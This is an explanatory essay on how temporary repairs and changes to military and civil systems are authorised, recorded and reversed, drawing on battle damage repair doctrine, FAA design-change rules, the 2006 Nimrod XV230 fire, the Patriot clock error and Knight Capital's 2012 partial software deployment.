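When an aircraft is damaged in training, the assessor also needs a formal qualification. *Conduct the Damage Assessment Evaluation*, part of the army bulletin that applies in those cases, assigns the assessment to a qualified aircraft technical inspector.

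### From combat exception to routine repair

Armies improvised repairs long before they wrote doctrine for them. German crews in the Second World War short-tracked damaged tanks to recover them. According to Lemire, many people trace the US Army's later interest to Israel's experience in the 1973 war. She cites estimates that 80% of Israeli tanks were damaged in the first 18 hours and that 75% of those returned to combat within the next 24 hours. Lemire took the figures from a 1989 study and did not separate expedient repairs from standard ones, so they are better evidence for fast repair in general than for improvisation.

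The US Army published its first battle damage repair manuals in 1983. The 1984 manual for the M113 opens each chapter with a warning in capitals that crews may use these repairs only in combat, at the commander's discretion. *MIL-PRF-63003B(TM)*, a specification for writing such manuals, contains the same restriction. Each repair was therefore justified only until the fighting ended.

Lemire thought the restriction had a drawback because the warnings encouraged soldiers to treat expedient repair as a rare exception. Most soldiers received little or no training in it. During the 1991 Gulf War, one observer reported that units were not making such repairs even when they were possible and necessary, and many units had no repair kits. The German army, by contrast, used expedient repairs daily when it lacked a part. Every officer and non-commissioned officer in its maintenance units was trained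 in the techniques and could authorise them. Lemire recommended that the US Army allow all non-destructive expedient repairs in peacetime.

American doctrine has since moved a long way in that direction. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps now allow non-standard repairs during normal operations so that equipment spends less time waiting for spares. They call some of these repairs "semi-permanent", partly because field workshops with 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools can make parts close to the manufacturer's specifications.

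The practical case for this change is strong, since soldiers are unlikely to do a repair well under fire if they have never practised it. But the permission no longer ends when the fighting does, so a unit that uses an expedient repair because a part is missing must rely on its own records and dates to ensure that someone replaces the repair.

### Four controls on a temporary repair

Battle damage repair has four controls that unrestricted improvisation lacks: a named person authorises the repair, the repair has stated limits, a record stays with the vehicle, and the permission has an end date.

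**Named authority** works well when the decision is urgent, because someone present can always make it. It also keeps the maintenance staff's classification of the danger separate from the commander's decision about whether the mission justifies it. However, this authority belongs to the unit, not to the body that approved the baseline. Each unit writes its own repair standards, so two units with the same vehicle could allow different repairs. The central authority learns about these repairs only if the records reach it.

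Stated limits are most useful when a driver can act on them, as with a speed limit of 10 miles per hour. They are less reliable when the underlying evidence is unclear. The U.S. Army's M113 manual lists no limitations for an oil pan plugged with a wooden peg and sealant, and cites no test of how long the peg lasts. Germany began live-fire trials at Meppen in 1981, in which crews tried to repair real vehicles damaged by explosives, partly to identify and validate such techniques. American teams joined only in 1986, after the M113 manual had come out. The procedures also state limits for each repair separately, so someone has to judge what a carrier with three repairs can safely do.

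In an emergency, the 1984 manual lets the crew attach the tag without filling it in, since the tag's main purpose is to help a mechanic find the repair later. The 2025 doctrine also accepts an incomplete tag in an emergency, but requires personnel to record the location and type of repair as soon as possible. The Chinook manual, *TM 1-1520-240-BD*, uses a red dash in the logbook to mark an aircraft that needs an inspection or whose condition is unknown. This is safer than leaving an old entry that describes the aircraft as sound.

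A crew can attach a physical tag only to a repair that has a location on the vehicle. If a drone crew lowers a detection threshold, there is nowhere to tie a tag, so the software would need to display the change.

The tagging rules also do not cover some changes. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps treat installing a fully serviceable part from a scrapped vehicle of the same type as a standard repair, which does not require a tag, although maintainers should still record the need for the part. But vehicles of the same type can contain different versions of a component. In the M113 family, for instance, improved shock absorbers are interchangeable with older ones, so a mechanic could change a carrier's configuration without having to tag the repair.

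**The end date** is the weakest control. The phrase "as soon as practicable" in the 1984 manual sets no deadline. The 2025 requirement for a specific date is better because an inspector can check whether that date has passed. But on that date maintainers may validate the repair for continued use, and the rule doesn't limit the number of renewals. Helicopter units replace some battle damage repairs as the fighting eases and the rest once the army moves to stability operations, so an aircraft could fly with one for months in a long campaign. A one-time flight has a much firmer limit because the permission ends when the aircraft lands.

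A unit can't meet a deadline for replacing a temporary fix if it doesn't have the part. Lemire suggested that units could save money by not stocking parts for which a good expedient repair exists. One example was the M1 tank's blasting machine, a backup device that fires the main gun if the vehicle loses electrical power. A gunner can hot-wire the firing mechanism in 15 minutes, whereas replacing the device takes 30 minutes plus the time to bring the tank and the spare together. Leaving out this device and seven wiring harnesses would cut $6,463 from the cost of the tank's standard parts list. This makes sense for a short battle, but a unit without the part can't restore the standard configuration afterward, so the expedient repair would remain until the supply system delivered one.

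### Do units record and reverse the repairs?

There is reasonable evidence that expedient repairs can return vehicles to use. In the 1987 trials at Meppen, crews restored 90% of the damaged vehicles to at least partial operation. The trials did not measure whether a unit in the field would record such repairs and replace them weeks later.

U.S. Army doctrine gives reasons to expect gaps in repair records. The helicopter manual describes record-keeping as a significant challenge in large-scale combat and says a recovery team is unlikely to stop to write in an aircraft's logbook. Units may use paper records if the commander approves, and must correct the computer records at the first opportunity after the fighting. By then, the people who made a repair may have moved to another unit or become casualties. Neither the helicopter manual's rules on records nor the 2025 rules for vehicles include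 figures on how many repairs units recorded or later replaced.

The army had trouble in the 1990s tracking even the modifications it had ordered, which mechanics did not usually install under fire. This is another reason to doubt that temporary repairs stay temporary. The comparison is imperfect, because a tag on a damaged part is easier to notice than an approved component that looks normal. Parts shortages like those of that decade would also delay replacing temporary repairs.

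An audit could measure what share of non-standard repairs units fail to record and how many temporary repairs outlast their permission. Inspectors would note every non-standard repair on vehicles and aircraft returning from an operation and compare the list with the tags, forms and computer entries. Six months later, they would check the same machines and count the repairs still in place past their stated dates.

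## When does a modified aircraft stop being certified?

A helicopter with a battle damage repair departs from its approved design for a limited time, but a new antenna or fuel pipe may stay on an aircraft for decades. Under US civil rules, an aircraft's certificate remains in force only while its owner maintains and alters it as the regulations require, so an improperly altered aircraft can be illegal to fly even if it flies well. A properly approved aircraft can also be dangerous. In September 2006, 14 British service personnel died aboard a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod after a fire. The fuel probably came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, a capability the RAF had added to the design in a hurry and later made permanent.

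### Type design and the individual aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation authority, first approves a design, with a *type certificate*, and then approves each aircraft built to it. Peri, in *Shop Talk*, an advice column for aircraft owners, cites the legal definition of a *type design*. It includes the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft's configuration, and the materials and manufacturing processes on which its strength depends.

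Each aircraft then receives its own airworthiness certificate if it conforms to the type design and is in a condition for safe operation. The type design is the baseline, and the conformity check is an audit against it. An owner who wants to depart from the baseline needs an approved design change and a record that this particular aircraft has it.

### Minor and major changes

Section 21.93 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations classifies design changes as minor or major. According to eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, which gives the rules as of August 2026, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, so adding a 50-gram part is a major change if the part could jam a control.

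Minor changes can be approved, under a method the FAA accepts, before the FAA has seen any data on them. For a major change, the applicant must supply data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and sign a statement of compliance. An applicant who calls a change minor therefore faces less scrutiny, which is a reason to be wary of borderline cases.

The rule doesn't define how large an "appreciable" effect is. In 2009 the FAA drafted guidance to make classification more consistent. According to a copy marked up by the Aviation Suppliers Association (2009), a rigorous analysis may be unnecessary when a change is clearly major or clearly minor. But AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reports that an association of parts makers thought the draft added uncertainty and objected that it seemed to require a *supplemental type certificate* for some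 changes that did not warrant one.

A supplemental type certificate approves a major change to an existing design. It is the usual route for a company that did not design the aircraft, such as a firm that sells a satellite antenna for airliners. The original manufacturer can amend its own type certificate instead. Lexaris' *14 CFR Part 21* also requires the holder of a supplemental certificate to give written permission to anyone who uses it to alter an aircraft.

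A modified aircraft rarely needs a new type certificate. According to CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, one is required when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

Changes that were each approved separately can still be unsafe together. Supplemental certificates commonly make the installer responsible for checking that a change is compatible with earlier ones, because the company that designed the change, such as a new antenna, can't know what else is on every aircraft. The FAA also considers relevant earlier changes when it decides whether a new one is "significant". A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, and the applicant must then generally meet current safety rules instead of older ones. Guidance from the FAA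 (2022) has separate sections on the cumulative effect of successive changes and on removing changes.

Anyone who alters an aircraft must describe the work in its maintenance record, with the date and a signature. For a major alteration, that person normally also fills in FAA Form 337 and sends a copy to the FAA. The owner keeps another copy, which goes to the next owner when the aircraft is sold. The FAA therefore has a central file of major alterations. US Army headquarters had no such file for much of its equipment in the 1990s. Minor alterations appear only in the aircraft's own records, so the FAA does not know the exact configuration of every aircraft.

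### Military flight clearances

Armed forces certify their own aircraft. An approval usually describes the aircraft's configuration and the conditions in which a crew may fly it, so a change to either can require a new approval.

A US Army *airworthiness release* is a technical document that sets the instructions and limits for flying a given configuration safely. The governing regulation is AR 70-62, currently the US Army's *Airworthiness Qualification of Aircraft Systems* (2016). Its predecessor, the US Army's *Airworthiness Qualification of Aircraft Systems* (2007), brought unmanned aircraft into the process, but the Pentagon exempted small drones from airworthiness rules in 2025. *AR 70-62 Airworthiness Qualification of Aircraft Systems* describes the regulation as also covering equipment that someone carries aboard and uses in flight, such as a radio, if it affects airworthiness, even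 when the aircraft itself has not been modified.

The US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) issues *flight clearances*. Its process manual, NAVAIR (2016), applies to all aircraft that the Department of the Navy owns, leases, operates or modifies, and combines airworthiness with a review of cyber security. The manual implements edition F of the policy, but a later NAVAIR presentation names edition G as the one in force. According to the presentation, a clearance states the configuration that engineers assessed and its intended use, sets strict operating limits, and lists warnings for the operator about the remaining risks.

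An *interim flight clearance* covers a new or temporary configuration, normally until a set date. The US Navy treats an aircraft's standard flight and tactical manuals as its permanent clearance. If a change becomes permanent, its limits should move from the interim document into those manuals, where every crew will see them.

The services take many of their technical criteria from a common handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. lesliehenry1 reports in *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* that edition D came out on 29 May 2026 after three years of work. Edition D separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those they can leave until the aircraft enters operations. Each check is an examination, an analysis, a demonstration or a test. Edition D replaced the US Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). The European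 Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) had aligned all its criteria with that 2014 version.

The US Department of Defense described edition C of the handbook as guidance that nobody could cite as a requirement. An airworthiness authority selects the criteria that suit an aircraft, and these become the *certification basis*, the list that the aircraft must satisfy. Two aircraft certified with the same handbook may therefore have met different requirements.

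### Adding an external antenna

Suppose an operator wants to put a new radio antenna on top of an aircraft that weighs 5,000 kg empty. The antenna, its cable and its mounting plate weigh 6 kg, or 0.12% of that, so the effect on weight is negligible.

Balance depends on where the weight goes. If the aircraft's centre of gravity is 6 metres behind a reference point at the nose and the antenna is 10 metres behind it, the new centre of gravity is:

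(5,000 × 6 + 6 × 10) ÷ 5,006 = 6.005 metres

The centre of gravity moves back by about 5 millimetres. The permitted range on an aircraft of this size is probably tens of centimetres, so the antenna also meets the balance limits, unless earlier additions have already used up most of the range.

The effect on structure is larger. Drag on the antenna is half the air density, times the square of the speed, times the frontal area, times a drag coefficient that depends on shape. At 150 metres per second near sea level, an antenna with a frontal area of 0.02 square metres and a coefficient of 0.5 produces:

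½ × 1.2 × 150² × 0.02 × 0.5 = 135 newtons

That is about the weight of 14 kg, more than twice the weight of the whole installation, and it pulls on a thin metal skin. The installer must also drill holes for the bolts and cable. Stress concentrates around holes, and if the cabin is pressurised, the skin stretches on every flight and cracks can grow. An engineer would have to design a reinforcing plate and decide how often mechanics should inspect it.

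Electromagnetic effects are the hardest to judge by looking. The transmitter could disturb a navigation receiver or the flight controls, and a metal object on top of the fuselage may attract lightning. Testers would switch on the aircraft's other systems and watch for interference while the radio transmits on each of its frequencies. Edition C of the handbook has separate chapters on electromagnetic effects, structures, electrical systems and software.

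Installing this antenna is a major change because it affects the structure and perhaps other electronics, even though it hardly changes the aircraft's weight and balance. Replacing an antenna with a receive-only one of the same size and shape, on the same mounting, might be a minor change.

| Setting | Who approves the antenna | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|
| US civil, minor | A mechanic signs for the work, using accepted methods | Entry in the aircraft's records |
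| US civil, major | The FAA or an engineer acting for it approves the design; an authorised inspector signs for the installation | Supplemental type certificate or other approved data, and Form 337 |
| US Army | The army's airworthiness authority | Airworthiness release |
| US Navy | NAVAIR | Flight clearance, interim at first |
| US Air Force test aircraft | The test centre's chief engineer or a delegated engineer | Existing or new military flight release |

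The military approvals involve a similar amount of engineering. Abbott Aerospace's *ADS-62-SP* (2017), a copy of the US Army's data requirements for adding sensors to helicopters, requires drawings, schematics and performance data on every item in the system. The Air Force Test Center first compares a temporary test modification with the aircraft's current flight release. If the release already covers the modification, the aircraft can fly without a new release.

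### Refuelling equipment in 17 days

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 13 April 1982, soon after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked how quickly the manufacturer could fit the Nimrod with air-to-air refuelling. The islands were far beyond the aircraft's normal range. According to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, a Nimrod with a refuelling probe flew 14 days after the request. It connected with a tanker the next day, and the system was fully cleared in the air by 30 April.

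The test pilots checked how the aircraft handled with the probe, while a ground team tested the fuel transfer. These tests were sensible for an aircraft that had to reach the South Atlantic within weeks, but they could show little about what would happen after years of leaks, ageing seals and repeated refuelling.

Nimrod crews may have knowingly accepted at least one drawback. In a discussion reproduced by Old Cranwellians, Sir Freddie Sowrey recalled hearing that the refuelling hose blocked an escape hatch, and that one captain had to persuade his colleagues to accept it. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the crews could at least see that risk and weigh it against the needs of the war.

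The war ended in June 1982, and British Aerospace fitted a permanent version of the refuelling system in about 1989. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, identified this version as one of three design flaws that played a crucial part in the later accident. The distinction matters because the permanent version, unlike the wartime one, did not have to be finished in 17 days.

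### Fuel beside a hot duct

The other two flaws were older. The executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* dates the first to about 1969, when Hawker Siddeley fitted a *cross-feed duct*, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them on patrol. The second dates from about 1979, when British Aerospace connected a Supplementary Conditioning Pack (SCP), an extra cooling unit, to the same hot-air system.

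The ducts ran through the bottom of the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment crowded with fuel pipes and couplings. Leaking fuel could collect near a duct as hot as 400°C, and fuel can ignite without a spark on a surface that hot.

Refuelling in flight made an old safety feature dangerous. According to a column by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, relief valves released fuel outside the aircraft if a tank overfilled. The fuel fell onto the tarmac when the aircraft was on the ground, but in flight it blew back along the fuselage, and some entered the aircraft through gaps between panels. The valves still worked as designed, but their designers had assumed the aircraft would be standing still during refuelling.

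A tanker also pumped fuel at a higher rate and pressure than ground equipment. Refuelling pressure was normally 30 to 40 pounds per square inch, well within the system's limits. But when valves closed, the moving fuel caused surges, and modelling suggests that these may have exceeded the couplings' design pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. Nobody tried to model these surges until after the accident.

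The aircraft had more than 400 fuel couplings. Fuel leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, but the RAF did not analyse the trend, and its crews and engineers came to treat leaks as normal. The seals that the RAF bought for one type of coupling from 2000 also swelled on contact with aircraft fuel. Staff discovered the fault in 2005 but had not corrected the purchase specification a year later. This was ordinary configuration drift, but it may have had nothing to do with the accident if the fuel came from an overflow.

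### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand province, Afghanistan. It was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in October 1969. Haddon-Cave (2013) describes its last minutes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling from a TriStar tanker, the Nimrod's crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another compartment. The cabin lost pressure within a minute. Within two minutes, a camera operator reported flames from the rear of the right-hand engines. The crew sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people aboard died.

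The crew could not have put out the fire, which was in an inaccessible part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

Enemy forces in the area cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Investigators had photographs, recording equipment from the aircraft and knowledge of the design. The review was more certain about what lit the fire than about where the fuel came from:

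| Question | Finding | How sure the review was |
|---|---|---|
| What ignited the fuel? | The cross-feed/SCP duct in the right-hand No. 7 tank dry bay | No doubt |
| Where on the duct? | An insulating cover, or "muff", on the SCP section | Most probable |
| Where did the fuel come from? | An overflow during air-to-air refuelling | Most likely |
| | A leaking fuel coupling | Second most likely |
| | A coupling damaged by hot air from a failed duct | Possible, but much less likely |

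An earlier RAF Board of Inquiry had considered both a fuel overflow and a fuel leak. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes that new evidence led Haddon-Cave to favour the overflow. He rejected the coroner's different conclusion about the fuel as inconsistent with the evidence.

The refuelling system therefore probably contributed to the accident. If the fuel overflowed, the system released it directly. If a coupling leaked, pressure surges from refuelling may have contributed, but an old seal could also have failed by itself. The timing of the warnings fits an overflow, though a coupling could also have leaked during refuelling. The hot duct was a fatal hazard whichever way the fuel escaped.

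### A safety case that missed the fire risk

The MOD should have found the hazard before 2006. From September 2002, its regulations required a *safety case* for military aircraft. The MOD defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It should explain why the evidence is enough, not just list completed tests.

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the MOD's Nimrod project team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost about £400,000.

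BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many were unresolved. H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both groups. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable" on what the review called a manifestly inadequate basis. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The people involved believed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because an aircraft can fly for years without an accident if fuel seldom leaks near a hot surface. But leaks were becoming more common, and the RAF was using the Nimrod heavily over Iraq and Afghanistan. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave said the burst should have been a wake-up call.

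Haddon-Cave (2017) added in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case. Very few people there knew it existed. He also criticised military safety cases in general for describing old aircraft as they were designed, without considering wear and age.

The review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The one the MOD accepted clearly missed the danger. Whether a better one would have prevented the accident is a judgement, since someone would also have had to pay for a remedy and fit it in time. But H73 was already on the list, and just following up the open items should have led engineers to a hot duct among fuel pipes.

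The refuelling system on Nimrod XV230 began as an urgent modification in 1982 and became permanent with its paperwork in order. It was part of the approved design, a manufacturer had fitted it, and by 2005 the aircraft had a signed safety case. An auditor comparing the aircraft with its drawings would have found that the refuelling system matched them, but nobody had properly assessed how overflowing fuel might reach the hot-air ducts.

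### A new regulator

Haddon-Cave placed much of the blame on changes within the MOD. In 1998 an RAF review team warned that falling resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, and officials dismissed its report as emotive crew-room comment. According to The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the MOD then abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and let full airworthiness audits lapse. It also told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20%. The leader of the Nimrod project team had to deliver savings and support two wars while overseeing the safety case.

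As in the US Army of the 1990s, the people responsible for delivering a project now worked with less independent review.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) called for an independent airworthiness authority. In December 2009, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth told MPs how the government would create one (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010 and published its regulations in August 2011.

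Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that whoever wrote them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He recommended that the services write them in-house, keep them short and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The services would then be more likely to notice that an aircraft's use had changed.

New rules did not change habits immediately. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied RAF personnel in 2010–2011 and again in 2016. They found that early barriers to change included fear of litigation, too little safety expertise, and a "can-do" culture in which people routinely broke rules. They also found that leadership, training and publicity helped.

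### Would recertification ground the fleet?

Commanders have good reason to worry about stricter approval. If every change required a fresh investigation of the whole aircraft, the Nimrod could not have refuelled in flight during the Falklands War. A patrol aircraft that stays on the ground may leave ships or troops without warning of an attack. Any resulting deaths would not appear in an airworthiness report, so a regulator could easily give them too little weight.

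After the Nimrod accident, the coroner recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the British standard that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard requires people to reduce a risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It doesn't require an aircraft to be free of risk before it flies.

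Full recertification is also rare in civil aviation. An applicant for a major change often has to examine only the change and the areas it affects. Deciding what a change affects is difficult. Engineers who considered only the Nimrod's probe and new pipes might have ignored a hot-air duct in another compartment, although the relief valves connected the two hazards. A review limited to the affected areas works only if somebody traces such connections first.

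An urgent change can go ahead with a shorter review if the approval expires. Under US civil noise rules, for example, an operator can make certain temporary engine changes to a jet without a noise assessment, but only if the approved design forbids flying it in that condition for more than 90 days. An interim flight clearance can work similarly. In 1982, the MOD could have approved refuelling for the war and required an analysis of overflows and pressure surges before allowing it to continue in peacetime.

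An expiry date won't help if officials simply renew the approval, as maintainers can with an expedient repair. The reviewer at renewal should have to answer the questions that the first review skipped, and have the authority to restrict the aircraft, without necessarily grounding it, if the answers are poor. After the loss of XV230, the RAF stopped using the Nimrod's hot-air ducts in flight and later suspended air-to-air refuelling, which shortened patrols but kept the fleet flying.

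## How can a software patch leave a fleet inconsistent?

A software change can reach a fleet much faster than a new fuel pipe, but it can miss part of the fleet without any visible sign. In February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The army had released a correction nine days earlier, but it had not yet reached the battery. In August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician updated only seven of its eight order-routing servers.

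### A clock error in the Patriot

When a Patriot's radar detects a missile, its computer predicts where the missile will appear next. The computer calculates an area called the *range gate* and processes only what the radar picks up inside it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment someone switched it on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary numbers cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third. The digits run 0.000110011001100... without end. The computer's registers were 24 bits long, so it kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, this made the stored value too small by one part in 2^20,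 or about one part in a million:

0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds lost per tick

In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times, so the total error is:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) converts the error into metres:

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
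| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed of a Scud, the type of missile Iraq fired, as 3,750 miles per hour, and at that speed the last distance would be about 575 metres. The conclusion is the same at either speed, because the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours.

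### A correction in some places but not others

Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, pointed out that this error should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and the clock error is almost identical for both, so it should cancel when the computer subtracts one time from the other.

Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours. If the computer converts both times in the old way, it gets:

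360,000.656676 − 359,999.656677 = 0.999999 seconds

The result is wrong by about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimetres. But if the computer converts the later time accurately and the earlier one in the old way, it gets:

360,001.000 − 359,999.657 = 1.343 seconds

The extra 0.343 seconds puts the range gate 687 metres out of place.

Skeel found that the Patriot's software mixed two methods of converting the time. Programmers had modified the 20-year-old code several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and had added a more accurate conversion routine. The program needed that routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not inserted it in all of them.

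GAO attributed the failure to the 24-bit registers and did not mention a half-finished improvement. GAO and Skeel agreed on the size of the error, and Skeel also explained why it did not cancel, although he did not say who told him about the missing routine. If he was right, the Patriot would have tracked Scuds better with the old conversion everywhere than with the new one in only some places.

### The corrected software arrives a day late

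On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours of continuous running. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had decided against it because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown.

The office released corrected software on 16 February, only five days later. But delivering it to each site meant arranging aircraft and trucks in wartime, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

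Restarting the computer was a simple workaround in the meantime. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes in total and kept the shift to about 20%. The office could also have worked out a time limit from the Israeli data, because the shift grows in proportion to running time: 8 hours × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours.

Officials did not make that calculation, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. The army had designed the Patriot to move every few hours, but the batteries in Saudi Arabia stayed in place to guard airfields and ports. The designers of the Nimrod's relief valves had made a similar assumption about refuelling.

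The army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. GAO found that transport caused the delay at Dhahran, but a commander expecting an attack might reasonably postpone an installation.

The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but a corrected Patriot might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

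### One server out of eight

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' "parent" orders into "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once the parent order was filled.

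In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the *flag* (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July staff installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed.

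The programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which did not register when parent orders had been filled and so kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unintended holdings of $3.5 billion in some stocks and unintended short positions of $3.15 billion in others.

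From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on this warning. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them.

Staff then made the problem worse by trying to restore the previous version. They removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers while flagged orders were still arriving, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The old software had been safe in July only because nobody was sending orders with that flag.

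The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. This is plausible, because comparing eight servers is a small job, but the check alone would not have removed the broken Power Peg code. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

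### When a mixture is worse than either version

If Skeel was right about the Patriot, both failures came from mixing old and new. The Patriot could have tracked a Scud with either method of converting time if it used the same one throughout. Knight's servers likewise worked when their software and the orders they received were both old or both new.

When each drone works alone, a partial update can be better than none. If 700 of 1,000 drones receive a better threshold, the fleet is uneven, but those 700 have improved. The danger is greater when machines exchange data or act on the same commands. Suppose drones share detections by radio, and an update changes the model's confidence score from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100. A drone without the update, with a threshold of 0.80, would then accept a detection that an updated drone had scored at 5 out of 100. Each version could have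 passed all its tests, because testers would have run it only with drones on the same version.

### Version checks and impact analysis in aviation

Aircraft makers have to plan for mixed software versions, because an aircraft may carry two or more computers that do the same job. Their main software standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, with an identical European edition called ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets airworthiness rules.

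*Field-loadable software* is software that mechanics can install on the aircraft. Under this guidance, developers should give it a part number that can be checked after loading, protect it against corruption and partial loading, and prevent anyone from accidentally starting to load it in flight.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order the agency replaced in 2018, called for mechanics to check the software's part number before and after maintenance and record it in the log. If they could not verify it, the aircraft generally should not fly. For duplicate computers, the applicant had to state which versions could run side by side, and whether the aircraft could take off if the software had loaded on one computer but not the other. A similar rule at Knight would have required someone to decide whether SMARS could start trading with only seven servers updated.

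FAA's *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2023) contains the agency's current advice to operators. Inspectors can't tell from a part number whether someone has edited a file and kept the old number, so they may also need hashes, which are values calculated from a file's contents that change if the file is edited.

Before a changed version reaches an aircraft, its developer carries out a *change impact analysis*. This identifies the approved baseline, lists what will change, works out what else the change could affect, and decides which tests to repeat. FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( )* (2017) advises developers to include code that they have not edited but that the change affects. Several of these analyses apply directly to the Patriot and Knight:

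| Analysis | What the engineer looks for | What it might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Every part of the program that uses the changed value | The places in the Patriot's code that still converted time in the old way |
| Control flow | Which parts call or rely on one another | Power Peg's dependence on the counting step that Knight moved in 2005 |
| Configuration data | Settings that switch functions on or off | The old meaning of Knight's reused flag |
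| Timing and memory | Whether the program still runs fast enough and fits | Any delay from the Patriot's more accurate conversion routine |

The FAA's 2003 order also gave examples of changes that could harm safety, such as those that left less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time in reserve. It did not allow developers to call a change minor just because it altered few lines of code. The missing calls in the Patriot's software probably amounted to a handful of lines. Under the order, changing a control setting could be minor if the new value lay within a range that the developer had already tested and the authority had approved.

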